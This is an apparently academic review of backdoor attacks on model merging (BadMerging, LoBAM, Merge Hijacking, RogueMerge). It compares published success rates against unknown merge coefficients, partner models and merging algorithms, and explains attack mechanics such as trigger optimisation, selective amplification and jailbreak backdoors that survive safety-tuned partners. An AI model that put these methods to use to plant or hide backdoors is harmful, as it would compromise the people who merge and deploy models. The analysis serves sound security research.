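Apparently, fine-tuning a model on a task makes it much harder to fool on that task, and even 30% of the fine-tuning is enough to remove most of the trigger's effect. Zhang and colleagues give this explanation only for off-task attacks, but it fits the on-task numbers just as well. In the off-task test, the trigger alone scored 61.1% on a merge of the honest models, one of which had been trained on the task under attack.

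The 96.4% also describes an unusual situation, because someone who wants to classify CIFAR100 pictures would normally include a model trained on them. If that model is benign, the trigger alone succeeds 18.2% of the time. If it comes from the attacker, the full attack succeeds 98.1% of the time, so the malicious upload adds about 80 percentage points. It adds less in off-task attacks. With "Acura RL", a car, as the target class, the trigger alone succeeds 48.4% of the time in a merge with a benign CIFAR100 model, about half the full attack's 96.3%.

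Attacks on language models have so far left out the trigger optimisation. When Yuan and colleagues adapted BadMerging to language models as a baseline, they used a fixed trigger, reasoning that a coefficient of 0 means nobody merged the upload. Their 0% result therefore doesn't test the two-endpoint attack. It doesn't really test merging either, because the backdoor never worked in the uploaded model. On images, the interpolation loss alone had reached 100% attack success before the merge. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the loss doesn't suit models that generate text. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that the two-stage idea could extend to text generation, but left that for future work.

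### Amplification

The other response to an unknown coefficient is to amplify the backdoor. LoBAM assumes an attacker who only has the resources for LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less than full fine-tuning does. When Yin and colleagues switched BadMerging to LoRA, its on-task attack success fell from 98.6% to between 47% and 59%. LoBAM estimates which part of the uploader's task vector carries the backdoor and scales up only that part.

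Split the uploader's task vector into a skill part $s$ and a backdoor part $b$, and let $k$ be the amplification factor. The upload's contribution to the merge is then

$$\lambda_u (s + k\,b) = \lambda_u s + \lambda_u k\, b$$

Each time the coefficient halves, the attacker needs twice the amplification to keep the backdoor at the same strength. The attacker has to fix $k$ before knowing $\lambda_u$, so preparing for small coefficients means choosing a large $k$. The drawbacks of a large $k$ appear first in the uploaded model, which has a coefficient of 1 and therefore carries the backdoor part at $k$ times its original strength. Anyone deciding whether to merge that model will see how well it performs.

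In Yin and colleagues' image tests, the attack's success rate rose with amplification and then levelled off, at close to 99% in merges by task arithmetic. Amplification also moves the uploaded model away from the base model. At the strongest setting, its distance from the base was 158, compared with 62 for ordinary fine-tuned models. When Yin and colleagues multiplied the whole malicious model instead, success fell from 57% to below 1%, and they conclude that an attacker has to amplify selectively. This comparison is weak because they multiplied the complete weights, including those of the base model, which would break almost any network. Multiplying only the task vector would have been a fairer test.

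Yin and colleagues report attack success but not accuracy on clean inputs, so we can't tell from their results how much the amplification reduces that accuracy. Yuan and colleagues measured both when they used LoBAM as a baseline for Merge Hijacking. They merged three versions of Llama-3-8B by task arithmetic. The attacker's version was trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, one partner's to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and the other partner's to detect hate speech in tweets.

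| Merge | Attack success on the attacker's task, % | Accuracy on sentence pairs (attacker's task), % | Accuracy on questions, % | Accuracy on tweets, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All models honest | – | 77.8 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| LoBAM, smaller scale | 0.4 | 54.6 | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| LoBAM, larger scale | 100 | 50.6 | 71.8 | 60.8 |
| Merge Hijacking | 100 | 74.4 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

At the smaller scale, the attacker loses 23 points of accuracy on sentence pairs and gains nothing. At the larger scale, the attack always works, but accuracy on that task falls to chance and performance on the partners' tasks also drops. The uploaded models were even less accurate before the merge. They got 6% of the sentence pairs right at the smaller scale and none at the larger, on a task with two possible answers. Anyone who tested either model on even a few of these examples before merging would have discarded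 it.

The amplification an attacker needs also depends on the base model, so a factor that works on one may not work on another. At the same smaller scale, LoBAM scored 75.6% on Qwen-7B and 87.6% on Mistral-7B, but 0.4% on Llama-3-8B. The larger scale gave 100% on all three.

In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested LoBAM on longer, harder tasks. The backdoor worked in the merged model only 13% of the time on the attacker's own task and 38.7% of the time on the others. The attacker's fine-tuning also made the uploaded model worse at following instructions, which it was supposed to be good at. It scored only 71% of the base model's result, while an honest fine-tuned model scored 226%.

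Merge Hijacking also amplifies a backdoor, but it first thins out the part to be amplified and afterwards trains the upload on its own task again. These steps reduce the trade-off between attack success and accuracy but don't remove it. At the weakest amplification tested, the attack failed completely on the attacker's own task, though it worked every time on the partners' two tasks. At the strongest, accuracy on the question task dropped from 84.6% to 69.8%. For the coefficient used in that merge, the attack succeeds with little loss of accuracy over a range of amplifications between these two.

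BadMerging avoids much of this drawback because its trigger helps raise $m_0$. An attack that starts with a positive or only slightly negative $m_0$ needs a smaller $m_1$. LoBAM's image tests combined its amplification with BadMerging's training objective, which may partly explain why LoBAM did so much better there than in Yuan and colleagues' tests on language models, which used a fixed trigger word.

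### How low can a coefficient go?

Most published success rates come from coefficients close to 0.3. *RogueMerge* (Zhang et al.) varied the attacker's coefficient from 0.25 to 0.4 and left the partners' coefficients unchanged. The attack worked throughout this range, though success dropped slightly towards the lower end. On attack prompts similar to those used in training, a larger coefficient improved success considerably. The sweep is a useful test of how precisely an attacker has to guess the coefficient, but its highest value is only 1.6 times its lowest.

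Yuan and colleagues provide evidence for the *RogueMerge* argument that mergers avoid much smaller coefficients because the model's skill would suffer. They varied the uploader's share of a three-model merge and split the rest equally between the other two models. When the share was small, attack success was low, but the merged model's accuracy on the uploader's task was also close to chance. A merger who wanted that skill would have noticed and raised the share. The attack still did well at a share of 0.2, below the equal share of 0.33.

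But simple averaging gives every model an equal share, so no single model's share can be raised, and with only a few models that share falls below the range in the sweep. The default *RogueMerge* test for jailbreaking combines five models, which would get 0.2 each.

Whether a small coefficient hurts the attack also depends on the other models' coefficients. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the partners gained whatever share the attacker lost, so when the attacker's share was 0.2, each partner's was twice as large. In simple averaging, all the coefficients shrink together and the merged model moves back towards the base model. Yin and colleagues averaged six image models, which gives each a coefficient of about 0.17, and LoBAM's on-task success was between 96% and 99% for three sets of tasks. BadMerging with LoRA, the version without amplification, did about as well under averaging as under task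 arithmetic on two of the three sets, and better on the other (57.6% compared with 40.4%).

An attacker whose trigger was made for the base model benefits when the merged model stays close to that base. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason why, in their ablation, the optimised trigger on its own did best with the algorithms that keep the merged model closest to the base. A very small coefficient therefore does not necessarily weaken BadMerging. If no other model in the merge covers the attacker's task, lowering the coefficient towards 0 leads back to the situation in which the trigger alone scored 96%. With a fixed trigger word and no adversarial pattern behind it, backdoor success has to fall to roughly zero as the coefficient does, and the only unknown is the coefficient at which it falls.

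### Averaging models for the same task

Very small coefficients make the most sense when all the models do the same task. The argument that a coefficient of 0.1 adds too little skill holds only if one model supplies the skill. If ten people fine-tune the same base model on the same task and a merger averages the results, each model has a coefficient of 0.1 but the skill is present in full. In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues built merges of this kind, following the recipe in Wortsman and colleagues' *Model soups*. Averaging just two models beat the best single model, and accuracy rose further with more models before levelling off. A merger therefore has good reason to include many models and give each a small coefficient.

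In these merges, the success rate of ordinary backdoors quickly dropped to zero as the number of models grew. BadMerging's success rate also declined, but it stayed above 90% in every merge tested, with both simple averaging and RegMean.

That is the strongest evidence that a backdoor attack can survive small coefficients, but it relies on an assumption that the threat model doesn't mention, because the attacker has to decide in advance whether the upload will go into a merge of models for one task or for several. The base model is a poor stand-in for partners that are all trained on the attacker's task. For these merges, the attacker instead trains a clean model on that task and uses it to represent the merge at a coefficient of 0. This works because models fine-tuned for the same task end up close to each other.

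A wrong guess could greatly weaken the attack. Suppose an attacker optimises a trigger on the base model, expecting a merge of different tasks, but the merger averages the upload with nine honest models for the same task. Nine tenths of the merge comes from models that have learned the attacker's task properly. In the six-task merge, a single such model with a coefficient of 0.3 cut the trigger's own success from 96% to 18%. The malicious weights would have to make up the difference with a coefficient of 0.1, and the 90% results don't cover that case.

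It is also unclear how much of the 90% is due to the backdoor. As more models are merged, the uploaded weights contribute less, and the attack depends more on the trigger's effect on models that are almost entirely clean. In the limit, the attack is an adversarial pattern against clean classifiers. The ablation that separates the trigger from the trained weights covers only merges of different tasks, so it can't show how much each contributes here.

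No comparable measurement exists for language models. *RogueMerge* and *Merge Hijacking* both test their attacks on merges that combine different skills, where the person merging has a reason to keep each coefficient fairly large.

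## When the partner models are unknown

An uploader who guesses the coefficient correctly still doesn't know what the partners will add to the merge. Most attacks rely on the assumption that this hardly matters. The argument is that fine-tuning for different tasks moves the weights in different directions, so partners with unrelated skills should barely disturb a backdoor.

### How orthogonal are task vectors?

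The usual check is the cosine similarity of two task vectors:

$$\cos(\tau_i, \tau_j) = \frac{\tau_i \cdot \tau_j}{\lVert \tau_i \rVert \, \lVert \tau_j \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal and −1 when they are opposite. *BadMerging* reports an average of 0.042 between the task vectors of different image tasks. *RogueMerge* compares attack vectors with the partners' task vectors, and reports averages of −0.01 for a backdoor and 0.006 for jailbreaking. The second comparison is closer to what an attacker needs, because the attack has to survive the merge whether or not the accompanying skill does. Yuan and colleagues give no measurement. They cite earlier work for the claim that their backdoor is orthogonal to the tasks they trained it on, and assume that the same holds for partners they have never seen.

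A cosine of 0.042 does mean that there is little overlap. Suppose that $n$ partners have task vectors as long as the uploader's, that every model gets the coefficient $\lambda$, and that each partner's vector has a cosine of $c$ with the uploader's. The share of the uploader's vector in the merged update is then

$$\lambda\,(1 + n c)$$

With five partners, a coefficient of 0.3 and a cosine of 0.042, the share is 0.36. With exactly orthogonal partners it would be 0.30.

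The published figures are averages of cosines that can be positive or negative, so a few partners could overlap strongly with the attack even if the average is small. Neither paper gives the spread. The cosines are also larger than chance would produce, so the attack and the partners share a little structure, even if they are close to orthogonal. *RogueMerge* reports about 60 million weights in a LoRA fine-tune of Llama-3-8B. Two random vectors of that size typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{60{,}000{,}000}$, or 0.00013, and 0.006 is more than forty times as large.

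*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) attributes the near-orthogonality to specialisation, meaning that different tasks rely on different features inside the network. If that's right, the assumption should weaken whenever a partner relies on the same features as the attack. Orthogonality seems to help benign skills survive a merge. *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement* (2024) varied how much the task vectors of image models overlapped, and the merged models performed better as the cosine similarity between the vectors fell.

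### What a cosine of zero guarantees

Exactly orthogonal partners leave the uploader's share equal to its coefficient, but they can still change what that share does.

In one example, a network has two layers with one weight each, and its output is the input multiplied by both weights. Both weights are 1 in the base model. The uploader raises the first weight to 2, and a partner lowers the second to 0.8. Their task vectors are (1, 0) and (0, −0.2), which have a cosine of 0. Triggered inputs have the value 1, and the backdoor works if the output is above 1.25. Each model has a coefficient of 0.3.

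| Models added to the base | First weight | Second weight | Output | Does the backdoor work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uploader only | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.30 | Yes |
| Uploader and partner | 1.3 | 0.94 | 1.22 | No |

The partner left the uploader's change intact and still switched off the backdoor, because the signal passes through both weights.

What the attacker needs is a condition on outputs, which researchers call weight disentanglement. *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026) defines it for a whole set of tasks. Write $f(x; \theta)$ for the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on the input $x$. For any input from task $t$, the definition requires

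$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_j \lambda_j \tau_j\Big) = f\big(x;\, \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_t \tau_t\big)$$

This condition requires the merged model to behave on that input as if the other task vectors were absent. For a backdoor, the condition has to hold on triggered inputs, which do not appear in the benign partner models' training data.

Orthogonal task vectors can interfere even in a single layer. Suppose the uploader's task vector is (1, 1), the partner's is (−1, 1), and the output is the inner product of the weights and the input. On the input (1, 0), the uploader's vector adds 1 to the output and the partner's subtracts 1, so the uploader's effect disappears. On (0, 1), both vectors add 1. The interference cancels on average if the two inputs are equally common. But triggered inputs all contain the trigger, so nearly all of them may resemble (1, 0).

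The general version of this condition replaces the ordinary inner product with

$$\tau_u^\top \Sigma\, \tau_j$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how they vary. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that ordinary orthogonality is the right condition only when $\Sigma$ is proportional to the identity matrix, meaning that the inputs vary equally in every direction. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) comes to a similar view from inside the network. It models task vectors as mixtures of many capabilities that overlap in their effects, and concludes that making the vectors orthogonal isn't enough to remove the interference.

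This doesn't show that real partners break backdoors. In the two-layer example, the partner lowers the output by only 0.08, because its change is also multiplied by 0.3. A backdoor with a larger margin would survive. A small cosine isn't enough to tell whether a backdoor will survive a real partner, so success rates have to be measured on actual merges.

### The base model as a stand-in

BadMerging uses the base model as a stand-in for the merged honest models. This is accurate to the extent that the partners don't change how a model responds to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues measured this by applying the trigger alone to merges of the five honest models, using four merging algorithms.

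| Merging algorithm | Success on the attacker's task, % | Success on a partner's task, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task arithmetic | 96.4 | 61.1 |
| TIES | 98.3 | 64.1 |
| RegMean | 95.9 | 63.0 |
| AdaMerging | 97.2 | 48.8 |

The base model is a very good substitute for the unknown partners on the attacker's own task. None of the five partners had learned that task, so this is where the orthogonality argument should work.

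An off-task attack contradicts the argument because it needs a partner that has learned the target task, and that partner is therefore related to the attack. The target here was a car, the "Acura RL", and one of the honest models had learned to tell cars apart. That model is related to the attack even though its task vector is nearly orthogonal to the one for CIFAR100, the attacker's own task.

Adding the attacker's weights to the merge removes most of the shortfall, raising off-task success from 61.1% to 96.3% with task arithmetic and from 48.8% to 95.0% with AdaMerging. Cars were also the hardest of the five target tasks. With task arithmetic, success was above 99% when the target class came from the scene, satellite image, traffic sign or pet task. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower rates for cars to the many similar classes in that task, whose names the text encoder places close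 together.

Off-task attacks are less reliable than on-task attacks under harder conditions, though. Choosing a different car model as the target lowered their success to 86.8%. On the largest version of CLIP tested, off-task success ranged from 79.0% to 88.4%, depending on the merging algorithm, while on-task success was at least 94.5%.

Not knowing the partner's other classes matters much less. Zhang and colleagues built four new tasks that combined the "Acura RL" with randomly chosen classes from other datasets, such as pets. They fine-tuned a clean model for each task and merged it with the same malicious upload. The attack's success rate ranged from 95.8% to 97.6% across the original task and the four new ones.

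### Public datasets as a stand-in

Merge Hijacking uses stand-ins for the partners' tasks rather than for their weights. Yuan and colleagues train the backdoor on a mix of public datasets so that it doesn't depend on any single task, and hope it carries over to tasks outside the mix. The mix covers film-review sentiment, grammatical acceptability, whether two sentences mean the same thing, and text-message spam. It does not include the partners' question and hate-speech datasets.

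| Public datasets in the mixture | Lowest attack success on the three merged tasks, % | Accuracy on sentence pairs, % | Accuracy on questions, % | Accuracy on tweets, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.8 | 60.4 | 69.8 | 71.4 |
| 2 | 89.8 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| 3 | 95.8 | 73.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| 4 | 100 | 74.2 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| Honest merge | – | 77.8 | 84.6 | 85.8 |

A single public dataset is enough for the backdoor to work with unseen partners most of the time. The number of datasets has a larger effect on ordinary accuracy. With one dataset, accuracy is 14 to 17 points below that of the honest merge, but with four it is nearly normal. Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to cleaner and more general backdoor features. The larger mixtures also contained more examples, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from variety.

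The "unrelated" stand-ins still resemble the partners. Every task in the mixture, like the partners' tasks, is to assign a short label to a short text, and three of the four public datasets come from GLUE, the collection of language tests that also includes the question task. Such data would be a much poorer substitute for a partner trained to write long mathematical solutions.

### What it is worth to know the partners

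The most direct way to measure how much the attacker's ignorance of the partner models weakens the attack is to remove that ignorance and run the attack again. In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues did this by giving the attacker the partners' task vectors, so the attack no longer had to use the base model in their place.

| Attack | Success without the partners' vectors, % | Success with them, % |
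| --- | --- | --- |
| On-task | 98.1 | 100 |
| Off-task | 96.3 | 97.9 |

The attacker therefore loses less than two percentage points in either case by not knowing the partners. The attacker who knew the partners in this test may also have received information about the coefficients, since the paper defines the honest models' contribution as their task vectors already multiplied by their coefficients. If so, the loss from not knowing the partners alone is even smaller.

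However, this test could show only a small benefit from having the partners' vectors. The on-task attack already succeeded 98.1% of the time without them, so it could gain at most 1.9 points, and it gained all of them. Using them eliminated every on-task failure and nearly half of the off-task ones (from 3.7% to 2.1%). The result also comes from a single merge of six small image models with task arithmetic. The same experiment would be more informative where the attack does worse, for instance on the largest CLIP model or with partners that share the attacker's task. No comparable measurement exists for language models.

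### More partners and different partners

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many models went into the merge.

| Models in the merge | On-task success, % | Off-task success, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 99.9 | 97.3 |
| 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 |
| 8 | 92.5 | 93.8 |

The task arithmetic coefficient was 0.3 in every row, so the uploader's own contribution did not change and the decline must come from the partners. Some decline is expected even if all the partners are orthogonal, because the distance between the base model and the merged honest models then grows with the square root of their number. Seven partners therefore move the merge about 2.6 times as far from the attacker's stand-in as one partner does.

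On-task success drops most between the last two rows, but the kind of partner changes there as well as the number. Going by the paper's task order, the seventh and eighth models are for STL10 and ImageNet100. Both datasets are collections of everyday photographs, as is CIFAR100, the attacker's dataset. The earlier partners dealt with cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. When the two new partners joined, on-task success fell by 5.6 points, while off-task success, where the target was a car, fell by only 2.5. So the drop in on-task success may be due as much to what the new partners had learned as to their number.

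The tests of different task combinations are consistent with this interpretation. Each merge combines the attacker's CIFAR100 model with five partner models, and the off-task figures are averages over the merged tasks.

| Partners' tasks | On-task success, % | Off-task success, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images, cars, handwritten digits, pets, textures | 99.5 | 97.5 |
| Cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs, pets | 98.1 | 98.9 |
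| Satellite images, flowers, scenes, STL10, traffic signs | 96.3 | 99.7 |

The combination that includes STL10 has the lowest on-task success, though three merges are too few to prove anything. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the combination barely affects the attack, which is fair if the attacker is satisfied with 95% success. But the similarity of the partners' tasks looks like a better guide to when partners begin to matter than the number of partners.

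In Merge Hijacking, Yuan and colleagues merged between two and six language models, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time in every merge. Ordinary accuracy fell as they merged more models, with or without the attack. They attribute this mainly to each model's smaller share of the merge and to interference between tasks. Brief training on short classification tasks probably changes the weights very little, so six partners trained this way may interfere less than one heavily trained partner.

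Their tests with other people's models are therefore more informative. In one, they merged a malicious model trained on school mathematics problems with a published model for writing code. The backdoor worked 97.4% of the time on mathematics and 93.0% on programming problems. In another, the partners were two published mathematics models, one of them NVIDIA's OpenMath2, and the backdoor worked 81.2% of the time on the attacker's sentence pairs and 76.8% on mathematics. With partners that Yuan and colleagues had trained themselves, it never failed in merges by task arithmetic at the attack's default settings. The two-partner merge also gave the attacker a different task and probably a smaller share than the merge with the code model, so the partners may not fully explain its lower success rate.

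### Partners trained for the same task

Task vectors of models trained for the same task are the clearest exception to orthogonality. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński et al., 2025) reports cosines of 0.54 to 0.56 between them, compared with values close to zero for different tasks.

With a cosine of 0.55, nine partners and a coefficient of 0.1, the formula $\lambda(1 + nc)$ gives a share of about 0.6, so the merged model moves about 60% of the way along the uploader's task vector, although the uploader supplies only a tenth of the mixture. Most of that movement comes from the honest models and adds the honest skill. The backdoor still has a coefficient of 0.1, and it must overcome nine models that have learned the right answers for the pictures under attack.

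Pawlak and colleagues ran BadMerging in both situations, with CIFAR100 and then ImageNet100 as the attacker's task, and averaged the results over five target classes.

| Honest partners | Coefficient | Success with CIFAR100, % | Success with ImageNet100, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five, for different tasks | 0.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Five, for the same task | 0.2 | 34.9 | 97.0 |
| Nine, for the same task | 0.1 | 27.3 | 84.0 |

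The first two rows use the same number of models and the same coefficient, so the drop from 99.9% to 34.9% comes from the partners. This is by far the largest effect of unknown partners in these experiments. The cosine is a poor predictor of this effect, since same-task vectors overlap about equally for the two datasets (0.56 for CIFAR100 and 0.54 for ImageNet100), but five same-task partners defeat the attack most of the time on one dataset and hardly affect it on the other.

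The CIFAR100 results conflict with those in *BadMerging*, where success stayed above 90% in every same-task merge. The stand-in model used to prepare the trigger may explain the difference. For same-task merges, Zhang and colleagues use a clean model that the attacker has fine-tuned on the task. Pawlak and colleagues say they optimised their triggers against the base model and mention no separate version for same-task merges. If they used the base model throughout, their figures apply to an attacker who prepares for a merge of different tasks but ends up in a same-task merge. With five partners, that wrong guess would lower the attack's success rate by 65 points on CIFAR100 and 3 on ImageNet100.

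The target classes may also affect the success rate. Pawlak and colleagues used beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales for CIFAR100, while the default target in *BadMerging* was an aquarium fish. The 34.9% success rate also had a standard deviation of 15 points across runs. Neither paper tests which of these differences matters.

The weakness may not be permanent either. Pawlak and colleagues developed a stronger version of the attack, which reached 97.2% on CIFAR100 and 99.99% on ImageNet100 with nine same-task partners. It also assumes that the attacker contributes one model and knows nothing about the others.

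### Safety-tuned partners

A safety-tuned partner has learned to refuse harmful requests, the opposite of what a jailbreaking attack aims for. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues justify near-orthogonality on the grounds that honest partners learn general skills and aren't optimised for any attack objective. That reasoning doesn't cover a partner trained on the behaviour under attack, and Zhang and colleagues name safety vectors as a case in which the partners' interference may exceed the limit their attack prepares for.

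If the attack's vector and the safety vector were equally long and had a cosine of −0.5, the share of the attack left in the merge would fall from 0.3 to 0.15. This cosine is only illustrative, because the published average of 0.006 doesn't separate out safety-tuned partners. The jailbreaking tests in *RogueMerge* include such a partner, and the attack still succeeded 69.8% of the time with task arithmetic. But there is no matching result without the safety model, so we can't tell how much it protected the merge.

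Backdoors are probably less affected by a partner's safety training. The backdoor in *RogueMerge* makes the model print a harmless web address, which safety training does not specifically teach a model to refuse. A backdoor that outputs dangerous instructions might be suppressed more, since the partner has learned to refuse that kind of text.

### Partners that are themselves merges

People can upload merged models too, and someone else may then use them as partners in a new merge. This weakens the assumption because partners with different names and advertised skills may have been merged from some of the same models. None of the attack papers tests this case directly.

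Suppose that a merger combines four partners, each with a coefficient of 0.3, and that each partner is an equal average of the same chat model and a different specialist. Write $g$ for the chat model's task vector and $s_j$ for those of the specialists. The partners' total contribution is

$$0.3 \sum_{j=1}^{4} \frac{g + s_j}{2} = 0.6\,g + 0.15 \sum_{j=1}^{4} s_j$$

The chat model enters the merge with a coefficient of 0.6, twice what the merger set for any partner, and each specialist enters with 0.15. If the chat model has learned the attacker's task, the attacker in effect faces one same-task partner with a large coefficient. In the CIFAR100 ablation, one clean same-task model removed most of the trigger's effect even with a coefficient of 0.3.

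The closest evidence comes from *RogueMerge*, where a checkpoint mismatch lowered backdoor success by 15 points. *BadMerging* found a much smaller loss when the partners were unknown but the base was known.

The attacker can also benefit when a partner model already contains the malicious upload. If the partner is a merge that includes the upload with a coefficient of 0.3, and the new merger gives that partner a coefficient of 0.3, the upload's total coefficient rises by 0.09. The merger would see the upload only once in the list of models, even though the merge adds it twice.

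## When the merging algorithm is unknown

An uploader doesn't know whether the person merging the models will add the task vectors as they are or first trim, thin out or reweight them. None of the four single-upload attacks trains for more than one merging algorithm, but the most successful ones work about as well with TIES or DARE as with plain weighted addition.

### Why an attack on plain addition carries over

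Almost all the algorithms in the published tests fit one formula:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, T(\tau_i)$$

Here $T$ is whatever the algorithm does to a task vector before adding it. In task arithmetic $T$ changes nothing, and in TIES or DARE it deletes entries. The base model stays the same and the uploader's vector still goes into the sum, so the question is how much of it $T$ leaves:

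$$r = \frac{\tau_u \cdot T(\tau_u)}{\lVert \tau_u \rVert^2}$$

If the partners' vectors are orthogonal to the uploader's, the uploader's vector enters the merge with an effective coefficient of $\lambda_u r$. An attack that works across a range of coefficients should then work under any algorithm that keeps the effective coefficient within that range.

If TIES keeps the largest fifth of the entries by magnitude, and the entries follow a bell curve, that fifth holds about 65% of the vector's squared length, so a coefficient of 0.3 acts like one of 0.2 before the sign election. If DARE keeps a random fifth, those entries hold only 20% on average, but DARE multiplies them by five, which brings the average $r$ back to 1.

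A high $r$ doesn't guarantee that the part of the weights the attack needs survives the merge. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues argue that it usually does, because all six algorithms they tested preserve the functionally important part of the weights. This is plausible, since an algorithm that destroyed that part would also destroy the skills the person merging the models wants. But they don't measure that part separately, so the main evidence for their explanation is the success rates it is supposed to explain.

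### Operations that could break an attack

Random deletion adds noise to the task vector. With DARE, the noise is half as long as the task vector at a deletion rate of 0.2 and three times as long at 0.9. Most of this noise points in directions unrelated to the attack, but it could still make a backdoor with a narrow margin fail.

Sign election in TIES can remove entries that survived trimming. If six models are each trimmed to their largest fifth of entries, and the positions and signs of those entries are unrelated across models, each of the five partners has a 10% chance of having the opposite sign at the position of a given entry the uploader's model kept. The chance that none of them opposes the entry is $0.9^5$, or 59%. An opposed entry survives if its sign has the larger total magnitude, which favours attacks with large entries.

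Activation-informed merging (AIM) scales individual weights using activations, the signals inside the network. If the person merging the models uses sample inputs without the trigger, these activations carry little information about which weights the backdoor needs. AIM could shrink those weights by chance, but it can't identify them.

The same limit applies to algorithms that compute coefficients from data. AdaMerging chooses coefficients that make the merged model's predictions on clean examples as confident as possible, and a backdoor that stays inactive on those examples hardly affects the result. RegMean can weaken the upload for a different reason. Its coefficients add up to one (or to the identity matrix, in a layer with many weights), so six models get 0.17 each on average, compared with 0.3 in task arithmetic.

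### Results by algorithm

The table gives the backdoor success rate on the attacker's own task. A dash means that the paper reports no result for that algorithm.

| | BadMerging, % | Merge Hijacking, % | RogueMerge, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Base model* | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B |
| *Models in the merge* | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| *Attacker's task* | CIFAR100 pictures | Sentence pairs | Following instructions |
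| Task arithmetic | 98.1 | 100 | 100 |
| TIES | 99.3 | – | 100 |
| RegMean | 96.7 | – | – |
| AdaMerging | 99.5 | – | – |
| DARE | – | 94.6 | 100 |
| DELLA | – | 95.4 | 100 |
| Model Breadcrumbs | – | 92.6 | 100 |
| AIM | – | – | 100 |

Model Breadcrumbs removes the smallest and the very largest entries of each task vector. On the partners' tasks, RogueMerge's backdoor worked 96.3% of the time with DARE and at least 98.3% with the other five algorithms.

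*From Parameters to Feature Space*, which proposes a defence, re-tests BadMerging with TIES. Without the defence, the results are close to the original ones, at 99.7% on the targeted task and an average of 78.9% across the other five.

Changing the base model affected RogueMerge's backdoor more than changing the merging algorithm did. With task arithmetic on Qwen-2.5-7B, the backdoor worked 73% of the time on the attacker's task and 88.7% of the time on the partners'.

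Success rates of 100% can hide real differences between algorithms, because an attack with a large margin succeeds whether the algorithm helps or hurts it. LoBAM, which Zhang and colleagues ran as a baseline in the same merges, succeeds less often, so its results can show these differences. Its backdoor success on the partners' tasks was 38.7% with task arithmetic, 69.7% with TIES, 73.7% with DELLA and 25.3% with AIM. Deleting small entries, as TIES and DELLA do, helped this attack, probably because LoBAM amplifies its backdoor enough for the backdoor's entries to survive trimming while much of the partners' interference disappears.

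### Staying close to the base model

BadMerging combines a trigger optimised on the base model with weights trained to respond to it. In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately with each algorithm, using CIFAR100 as the attacker's task. The last column shows attacks on a partner's task, with a car as the target class. Surgery is a correction module used here on top of AdaMerging.

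| Merging algorithm | Trigger only, % | Trained weights only, % | Both, % | Both, on a partner's task, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task arithmetic | 18.2 | 21.8 | 98.1 | 96.3 |
| TIES | 52.3 | 5.2 | 99.3 | 90.3 |
| RegMean | 42.2 | 2.9 | 96.7 | 89.2 |
| AdaMerging | 23.2 | 7.9 | 99.5 | 95.0 |
| Surgery | 11.5 | 2.4 | 99.2 | 90.8 |

Switching from task arithmetic to TIES or RegMean makes the trained weights much less effective and the trigger much more effective. Zhang and colleagues attribute the trigger's gain to these merges staying closer to the base model. They don't report distances, but RegMean's smaller average coefficient is consistent with this explanation. A smaller coefficient also weakens whatever the attacker trained into the upload, which would explain why the trained weights become less effective.

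The two effects roughly cancel on the attacker's own task, which helps explain why the full attack hardly changes between algorithms. They offset each other less when the attack targets a partner's task. The success rate of the trigger alone rises only from 48.4% with task arithmetic to 54.5% with TIES and 57.5% with RegMean, and the full attack loses six or seven points. On ViT-L/14, the gap between task arithmetic and RegMean widens to nine points.

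Surgery is an exception. Each part of the attack succeeds less often with it than with task arithmetic, yet the full attack succeeds 99.2% of the time. The separate success rates aren't enough to predict the combined one, probably because they don't measure how narrowly each part fails.

### Why deletion costs some attacks more than others

Yuan and colleagues found the same ranking of merging algorithms for Merge Hijacking on three base models. The attack's success rate was 100% with task arithmetic, 93% to 96% with DARE and DELLA, and 90% to 93% with Model Breadcrumbs. LoBAM at its smaller scale also did worst with Breadcrumbs on Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B. Both attacks amplify a backdoor, and Breadcrumbs is the only one of these algorithms that removes the largest entries, so it may remove part of what the attacker amplified. RogueMerge doesn't rely on a fixed amplification, and its success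 rate barely fell with Breadcrumbs.

Two details make these figures less reliable. Merge Hijacking's Breadcrumbs results for Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B are identical to the decimal on all three tasks, so one set may be a copying error. Yuan and colleagues also set DARE's deletion rate to only 20%, although Yu and colleagues, who introduced DARE, could often delete 90% or more. At 90%, the noise would be six times as long as at 20%, and Yuan and colleagues report no result for that rate.

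TrojanMerge gives some idea of what heavier deletion can do, although it studies a different situation, in which the attacker supplies both models. At the best setting for each algorithm, the merged Llama 3 model gave harmful answers 81.0% of the time with task arithmetic, 80.1% with DARE, 88.1% with TIES and 80.2% with KnOTS, which aligns the models' updates before merging them. With DARE at a deletion rate of 0.8, the figure fell to 14.2%. The deletion rate therefore mattered far more than the choice among the four algorithms.

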